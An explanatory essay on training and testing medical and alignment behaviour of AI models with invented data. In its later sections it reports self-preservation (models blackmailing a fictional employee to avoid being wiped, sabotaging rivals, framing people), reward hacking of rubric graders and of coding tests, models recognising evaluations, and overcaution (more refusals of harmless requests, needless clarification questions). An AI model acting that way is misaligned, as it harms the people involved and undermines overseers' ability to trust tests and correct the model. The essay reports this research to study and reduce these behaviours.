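In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, looked for this problem. They trained a version of the same small model on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models then checked the answers. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly counted as met by the grader all three checkers judged unmet.

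With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of false credit rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% and then fell, losing a quarter of its gain, while the reward kept rising. Developers who watched only the reward would have kept training a model that was getting worse. With the better grader, false credit stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended at 31.6%.

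The graders mistakenly gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or merely covered the right general topic. For example, an answer that told the mother to watch for "warning signs" without naming any might earn the 6 points for listing them.

Problems remained even with a better grader. The three strong models rated the trained model's answers above those from before training when they used the rubric, but below them when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

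These judges were language models, and physicians might have disagreed with them. Unlike HealthBench's rubrics, the training rubrics also contained no penalties, so adding a false statement that no criterion mentioned didn't lower a model's score. Penalties would probably help, but only against mistakes that the physicians had thought of. HealthBench Professional now adjusts its scores for length, so writing longer answers is no longer an easy way to gain points.

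### Training on invented clinic letters

Developers also use invented text to teach models to read medical records, and researchers have directly compared invented and real training material for this task.

Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, wanted small models that could find how often a patient has seizures and run on a hospital's own computers. Doctors might write "four to five a month" or "none since I last saw her". GPT-5 wrote 500 such descriptions, which people labelled and turned into templates with changeable numbers. GPT-5 then worked the descriptions into letters modelled on ten real ones from King's College Hospital in London, with identifying details removed. Finally, GPT-5 read each letter, and the researchers kept only those from which it recovered the right label. This produced 15,099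 letters for about £300.

The researchers trained seven models on synthetic or real letters and tested them on both kinds. The table gives the range of results across the seven models for sorting letters into four groups: frequent seizures, infrequent seizures, no seizures and unknown.

| Training letters | Correct on 300 real letters | Correct on 1,166 synthetic letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,481 real | 83–86% | 66–70% |
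| 1,548 synthetic | 80–83% | 77–87% |

All seven models did slightly better on real letters after training on real letters than after training on synthetic ones. The gap is small, since three percentage points is nine letters, and always answering "unknown" would have been right 54% of the time. On synthetic letters, training on synthetic letters gave better results, and the gap was much larger. Gan and colleagues think that models trained on real letters may have relied on one hospital's habits of wording. But the same process produced the synthetic training and test letters, which gave models trained on synthetic letters an advantage.

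Synthetic letters are easy to produce, so the researchers could use more of them. When trained on 15,000 synthetic letters, the two models got 84.7% and 85.8% of the real letters right, compared with about 83% when trained on 1,481 real letters.

The synthetic letters also had better labels. Each came with an explanation and the passage that supported the answer, while clinicians had labelled the real letters only with a frequency. When both kinds had plain numbers as labels, and the researchers scored the answers in ten narrower groups, the seven models got 68–72% of the real letters right after synthetic training and 74–80% after real training. The models therefore learned more from each real letter. The synthetic set compensated with more letters and richer labels, but a hospital could add richer labels to real letters by paying clinicians to write them.

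The task also suits invented text unusually well because the right answer is in the letter, so even an invented letter can be labeled correctly. That would not be possible if the question were which drug would stop the patient's seizures.

In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) surveyed models trained on invented consultations, handovers, emergency calls and patients' messages. They found that most studies tested the models only on synthetic text, often because no labelled real text existed. Such tests can mislead developers. In the seizure study, a developer with only the synthetic test letters would have concluded that real letters were much worse for training than synthetic ones.

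### How invented records differ from real ones

Two neurologists read 60 letters from the seizure study, half of them synthetic, without knowing which were which. Both recognised every real letter as a doctor's work. One mistook one synthetic letter for a real one, and the other mistook seven. The synthetic letters were too orderly and thorough, and they described blood tests and examinations that are unusual in routine British follow-up. Models trained on them could still find seizure frequencies in real letters, so synthetic text can be useful for a narrow task even when specialists can tell it isn't real.

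Other tasks may depend more on the details. In *Almost Clinical* (2026), Sharoff, Baker and colleagues had two small models write mental health records for 12,960 invented patients. One of the researchers, a professor of mental health nursing, reviewed 192 of the documents. Most were coherent and used suitable terms, but some contained mistakes about medication and diagnosis, or lacked the detail a clinician would need. Some of the wording resembled research papers, textbooks or court reports, probably because the models were trained on many of those and few real records.

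The researchers also counted expressions of likelihood, obligation or willingness. Of the 724 in the sample, 82% concerned what somebody should or must do, and only 8% concerned how likely something was. The study had no real records for comparison, and stronger models may write differently. But if a model were trained on documents like these, its training data would contain far more examples of giving instructions than of expressing doubt, and expressing doubt is one of the skills that HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria to measure.

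## Medical language models tested on written cases and on real patients

HealthBench and most other tests of medical AI use written cases, but a good answer to a written case may not lead to good care. Researchers who tested doctors with vignettes had the same worry, so they compared doctors' answers with what the doctors did in practice. An actor, called a standardised patient, visits a doctor unannounced and presents rehearsed symptoms. Some weeks later, an interviewer gives the same doctor a vignette with the same symptoms and asks what the doctor would do.

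### What doctors know and what they do

In one such case, the patient has had a cough and fever for two to three weeks, and the doctor should suspect tuberculosis. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* says the doctor should order a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or refer the patient. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* reports that village and township doctors handled 81% of the vignettes correctly but only about 36% of the actors' visits. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that the share of doctors in Delhi who chose an X-ray or sputum test was 62 percentage points higher in the vignettes than in the visits. In both countries, doctors also gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they later said they would.

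Researchers call this the know-do gap. Lack of knowledge can't explain it, because the same doctors gave the right answer when asked. They may have tried harder on the vignette because they knew it was a test, and real consultations probably also involve time pressure, cost and patients who expect to be given medicine.

The gap between what health workers know and what they do varies by task. In *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice*, 84% of Ethiopian health workers knew to find out whether a sick child had diarrhoea, but 41% did. In contrast, 32% mentioned checking for blood in the stool and 43% checked, a difference that could be due to chance.

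There is also evidence in favour of vignettes. *Vignette Research Methodology* cites a study by Peabody and colleagues that used actors' visits as the standard and found vignettes closer to it than patients' charts. This is compatible with a large gap between what doctors know and what they do, because charts miss things that doctors do but never write down. Vignettes can therefore overstate a clinic's quality and still be the best inexpensive way to measure it.

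They seem much worse at showing which individual doctors are good. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* compared doctors' scores on computer-simulated patients with their scores on unannounced visits from actors posing as patients in seven Chinese cities. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.37 for taking a history and −0.03 for ordering tests. The researchers could match only 146 of the 720 visits, so the exact figures are uncertain.

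The know-do gap is partly an argument for training on hypothetical cases. If a developer used what the rural Chinese doctors did with the actors as the right answers, about 64% of the labels would be wrong, compared with 19% if the developer used the same doctors' answers to vignettes. But the gap is also an argument against testing with vignettes, which would make those doctors look more than twice as good as they are.

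### Exam questions

Fatigue and queues of patients don't affect a language model, so its own know-do gap may be smaller than a clinician's. But it depends on other people to supply the facts and act on its answer, and tests differ in how much of this they include.

| Kind of test | Patient | Who collects the facts | Who acts on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | Usually invented | The question's author | Nobody |
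| Simulated consultation | Invented or based on a past patient | The model | Nobody |
| Hospital record | Real | Doctors and nurses | Nobody |
| Scenario given to a member of the public | Invented | The participant and the model | The participant, by choosing an answer |
| Use in a clinic | Real | The clinician | The clinician and the patient |

Exam questions leave out the most about real patients, and models have almost no room left to improve on them. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company OpenEvidence announced the first perfect score on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, in September 2026.

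A doctor who passes such an exam has usually also learned much that it doesn't test. A model's pass is weaker evidence of that wider knowledge, because models and people find different questions hard. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave 12 model set-ups the Spanish exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best one got 94.8% right. The correlation between how hard a question was for people and for models was 0.40, compared with 0.63 in a simulation that treated the models simply as stronger human candidates. The models also did worse on questions with images, even when they received the images.

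### Models and members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested how well ordinary people can get medical answers from a language model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, and revised each one until they agreed on what the patient should do. The choices ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

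The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant imagined having the symptoms, chose what to do and named the medical conditions that led them to that choice.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming conditions.

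The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations. When they didn't, it was often because participants had left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many participants also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate.

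The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was advised to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

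In a further test, GPT-4o took the participants' place, with instructions to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones. They also behaved too consistently, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get right, and did not predict how well real people would name conditions. A model playing a patient probably still draws on its medical knowledge of which symptoms matter, even when instructed to act as if it had none.

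This is the best evidence here that models can do well on written cases but worse when people use them, because the researchers kept the models and scenarios the same and added people. However, the participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The data also come from 2024, and a newer model that asks better questions could recover much of what participants left out, though it would still have to persuade them to choose the right suggestion.

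### Text from real records

Exam questions are also much tidier than the notes that clinicians write. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks they compiled from hospital notes, case reports, online consultations and other real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks include finding symptoms in a note, predicting a disease, summarising a record and assigning billing codes. The highest score without examples in the prompt was 44.8 out of 100, by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

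The best model's score of 44.8 is an average over tasks, each with its own measure of quality, so a model could get it by doing every task moderately well. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) contrasted the 44.8 with a score as high as 92 on medical exams, and misread it as showing that even the best model handled fewer than half of the tasks.

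The tasks changed along with the text, so the 47-point difference doesn't measure the effect of messy text alone either. Picking one of a few answers is easier than producing the exact code that a hospital used. When Wu and colleagues showed the models five solved examples of each task, 91 of the 95 models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5. Part of the original shortfall was probably due to unfamiliarity with the format, because five randomly chosen examples can show a model what form of answer a task requires but can't teach it much medicine.

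BRIDGE also gives some reason to doubt that extra medical training helps with real notes. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a small general model given further medical training, scored 20.2, while the standard version scored 29.0. Most of the other medical models also failed to beat comparable general ones. Some of the medical models did much better when given the five examples, which suggests that their training had made them worse at following unfamiliar instructions rather than destroying their knowledge.

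### Diagnosis in the emergency room

A study in *Science* gives a much more favourable picture of how models handle real records. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, using only what the record contained by then. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

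| Point in the stay | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor has seen the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, the model diagnosed nine more of them correctly than the better physician did. By admission, the difference was two patients. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model works with the emergency department's messy data. The results support this for diagnosis, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only do well on clean text.

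However, somebody had already examined the patients and decided what to write down. The later notes probably also contained the treating doctors' suspicions, which would have helped both the model and the two physicians. The study shows that o1 could give a good second opinion from a record, but not that it could have collected the facts itself or that using it would have helped the patients. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgently to treat someone and where to send them, which matters more at that stage than naming the disease.

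The same paper includes tests on written cases, where the model's lead was sometimes much larger. On five vignettes about what to do next for a patient, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. The tests on written cases and on real patients use different scoring, so the leads are not strictly comparable, but a developer who had seen only the vignette results could easily have expected too much of the model with real patients.

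In an earlier study using six diagnostic vignettes, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. This suggests that people with medical training can also struggle to use a good model effectively.

Microsoft's system MAI-DxO had to collect more of the facts itself. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, also published in *Science*, in which the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

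The second comparison is more relevant to everyday care because the first used famously hard cases, which are extremely unrepresentative. The AI still led by 33 points on the typical cases, which is strong evidence that it can decide what to ask and which tests to order. But the simulation answered whatever question it received, while the real people in Bean and colleagues' study forgot symptoms and misunderstood advice. That study's simulated users were a poor guide to the real ones.

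### An AI safety net in Nairobi

At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before going on. The tool used GPT-4o with written instructions that included Kenyan guidelines, so Penda did not have to train a model on its own cases.

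Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse the data. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

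The benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. A test of GPT-4o on written cases would have given the same score before and after these changes.

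The raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore have been better record-keeping. Sending actors posing as patients to the clinics would have helped to separate better care from better records. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that this may be because a language model had also advised the clinicians, who could have learned to write notes that such a model rates highly.

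Patients did not clearly benefit. Only about 38% of patients answered a phone call eight days after the visit. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. The physicians found a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet more than 95% of the patients who answered felt better. Most people who visit such a clinic probably recover whatever the clinician does, so feeling better is a weak test of the advice.

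Whether patients sought care elsewhere would have been a misleading measure of the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A system rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could therefore learn to hand out unnecessary drugs.

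### The randomised follow-up

A second, more independent trial followed patients more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

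Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw figures slightly favour ordinary care, but the adjusted ones favour the AI. This is probably because the researchers randomised clinicians across the whole network, which left the groups uneven within clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics with more AI patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. This is the kind of imbalance Worrall had in mind, so the adjusted estimate is encouraging only if the adjustment is right.

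The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. It enrolled enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but the adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% with 80% probability would take roughly 32,000 patients, using the planners' allowance for patients who share a clinician. For rarer events such as deaths, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which the required number exceeds 100,000.

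The clinicians' written work improved again. In 2,000 visits that the experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, which is closer to measuring what they did. In trials of older software, Garg and colleagues also found better decisions on paper but little visible change for patients.

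Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Even perfect advice would have had a limited effect on these patients, so the trial measures the combined effect of the tool and how clinicians used it more than the quality of the advice.

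Some benefits would also take longer than two weeks to appear. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard an unusual sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and his cold had cleared up, a 14-day follow-up would have recorded the visit as a success, unless someone else had found the defect by then.

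## Anthropic's invented dilemmas for training Claude

Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Developers rely heavily on invented situations for this training because they have few real cases to follow up, whereas Penda Health could at least phone its patients and ask how they were. A developer who wants a model never to blackmail anyone, for example, has hardly any real cases to study and does not want more.

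In a well-known Anthropic test, a model that handles a company's email reads that Kyle, a fictional employee, is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Researchers call this a honeypot scenario because it gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier models sometimes resorted to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

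Records of real use would not have helped much. Nearly all the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, such as an email account. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the same research, concludes that this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. When a company gives a model a new ability, it has no records of the model using that ability, so someone has to imagine the situations. Even with a log of real blackmail, someone would still have to judge what the model should have done.

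### Who writes the cases

People now mostly write the principles, and models write the cases and answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles and had a model use them to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers. A model then judged which of two answers was less harmful, and those judgements became the training labels. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts that invited harmful answers, and a model wrote another 140,335. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI argued that such training gives the model the labels but not the principles. It showed a model its safety rules while the model reasoned and answered, then removed the rules from the transcripts and trained on the rest. The trained model learned to recall and apply the rules without anyone having to write example answers.

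Anthropic now sets out how Claude should behave, and why, in a document it calls a constitution. When Claude writes an answer to fit the constitution, the answer is an indirect expert label, because Claude settles each case by interpreting a document that reflects its writers' judgement. Using a model solves one of Watson for Oncology's problems, because a model can write tens of thousands of cases, while two doctors managed a few hundred. But if Claude misreads a principle, it may repeat the mistake in every case that involves that principle.

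### Training on near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of honeypot, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. As a first remedy, the researchers had Claude invent tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in almost the same situation as the test.

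The researchers then gave the model extra instructions for writing new answers, such as to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers more often explained what was wrong with misbehaving, and training on the best set cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

Two published transcripts show the difference, though both answers would get the label "did not misbehave". In one of the plain answers, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It dwells on the accidents the rival might cause and rejects sabotage in two sentences. In an answer written with the extra instructions, an AI that could alter its performance data explains that this would be falsifying records. It plans to document the problem and object through proper channels.

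An example of a correct action can teach the wrong lesson if it gives no reason or a bad one. A model that sees an AI decline to sabotage a rival might learn that sabotage is wrong, or only that it is risky. Before CAST, cardiologists who prescribed beta blockers to suppress extra heartbeats were taking a correct action for a bad reason.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
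|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots with answers that resist | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More honeypots of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### Giving advice instead of resisting temptation

The last row of the table comes from a very different set of cases, in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asks Claude what to do. Claude has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. To make these conversations, Claude invented a problem based on part of the constitution, improved the user's message, drafted an answer, and rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots.

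Kutasov and colleagues think that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They also tested versions of the data that each left out one step. Without the improvements to the users' messages, the rate of misbehaviour was 2% rather than 1%, a difference that could be chance. Without the final rewriting of the answers, it was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

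The quality of the answers therefore mattered far more than how polished the questions were. This also makes the 28-fold reduction in data harder to interpret. The honeypot answers do not seem to have been rewritten in the same way, so the advice data may have worked better partly because of its answers rather than its cases. Rewriting the honeypot answers too would have separated the two explanations.

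### Why the training should not resemble the test

A model can pass the blackmail test because it has learned not to harm people to protect itself, or because it has learned to behave well when it reads about an affair and a planned shutdown. Training on near-copies of the test can produce either result, and passing the test doesn't show which. Training on advice to users gives the model little chance to learn good behavior that is specific to the test scenario.

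An invented example shows how much this matters. A developer thinks there is a 50% chance that training taught the broad lesson. A model that learned it passes the test 95% of the time. A model that didn't passes 90% of the time if it trained on near-copies, but only 20% if it trained on advice. By Bayes' theorem, a pass raises the developer's confidence in the broad lesson to 51% after near-copies and to 83% after advice.

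Anthropic's results fit this reasoning. The models trained on honeypots did well on honeypots but did not improve on a broader automated assessment of their behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in that comparison.

The advice data were not wholly independent of the test. The researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them before it invented any cases. They also watched the honeypot scores while trying many versions of their datasets, and with enough versions, one will score well partly by luck. The broader assessment is therefore more convincing evidence, even though the researchers used an older version of it.

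Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the invented honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who ran only the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

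Sonnet 4.5 also often recognised when it was being tested (Fortune, 2025), which is called evaluation awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that responded to the blackmail emails and seemed to mark them as artificial. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, misbehaviour rose in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Part of its good score therefore came from recognising the test. Training on thousands of artificial honeypots may have made tests easier to recognise, but these results do not establish the cause.

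Anthropic declined to publish full results for the three honeypots in its report on Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic has since said that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has a perfect score on this evaluation. The score is weak evidence that Haiku 4.5 behaves well, because of those remarks. Anthropic reports that such remarks are significantly more common from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

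### Documents and stories about good AIs

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one honeypot when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model continued the scenario as if it were the opening of a drama, in the way science fiction often does. They tried to change how it predicted AIs would behave by training it on invented documents, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and papers about the constitution, and on stories in which AIs behave well.

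Training on a large set of these documents, including many stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the material was about blackmail. The 19% can't be compared with the 1% in the table because it covers only the blackmail test and comes from models that received little other alignment training.

One batch of about 12,000 stories showed characters handling criticism, setting boundaries and staying calm, often in ordinary conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the emphasis on mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

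They also worried that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled it better did tend to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe themselves, so some of what they learned may have been closer to facts about a character than to values of their own.

### The same examples can teach different values

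*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how such documents can change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. The researchers trained two copies of a small model on different invented documents, then fine-tuned both on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured more pro-American political positions.

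The cheese examples fit both explanations, and the documents determined which one the model adopted. Medical labels are ambiguous in the same way. A program trained on an invented chart labeled "operate" could learn that the girl's appendix is large or that her surgeon operates on every patient.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on honeypots in which a model learns that its company may replace it. The documents gave reasons not to fear this, some of them from Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without tools. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. A version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. The gap narrowed as the researchers added examples, and on Qwen3-32B both methods eventually brought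 misbehaviour close to zero. For that model, the documents mainly reduced the number of examples it needed.

The researchers also compared ways of writing the principles. They began with five bare rules, then added either the reasons for each rule or an equal length of more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Detailed rules cut this to 12%, and reasons cut it to 2%. This supports Anthropic's preference for explanation, but the version with reasons still contained the five rules, so the result does not show that rules are useless.

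Such documents may have little influence when later examples contradict them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a model to assign trading ships by a charter of rules instead of profit. The model followed the charter 90% of the time after fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, but only 13% when 2% of the examples favoured profit.

### Changing what a model reads from the start

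Li and colleagues added their documents after a model's general training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added theirs from the beginning. They trained small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs make good decisions when the stakes are high. They tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

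| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is weaker evidence than the fall from 40% to 6%, because the researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 documents on the situation in each question in the first set and none for the questions in the second. The advantage remained after the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

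Random guessing would give 50% on a two-option test, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect indifference more than bad intentions. Training on the documents produced a strong preference for the better option on the written test. These models were too weak for a test that required tool use, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have resisted a real chance to misbehave.

### Rewarding good behaviour in realistic conversations

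In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead of documents. A language model wrote conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, much like HealthBench's. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease cannot find a trial the model cited earlier. A good answer withdraws the claim and does not invent another source.

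These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A second model was trained with the same amount of computing on ordinary data only. The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, safety, health advice and similar qualities, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically clear on 30 tests, and the model was clearly worse on three.

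Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not clearly improve on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Difficult situations therefore taught the model little without a suitable reward. The comparison is cleaner than most in the field because only the standard for judging answers changed.

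In another experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Programming is very different from the training cases, although honesty about a medical trial and about a computer program may depend on the same habit.

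One drawback was that the model trained on all the traits refused more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals do not explain all of the improvement, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused. But some of the extra refusals in everyday conversations were probably of harmless requests.

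A team at Google DeepMind tried methods like Anthropic's on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on advice about dilemmas improved the model's behaviour on four quite different tests, including one that threatened its autonomy, so the approach can work on models other than Claude. The team also wrote conversations in which it was sensible to ask for missing information, to teach the model to do so. These taught it to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

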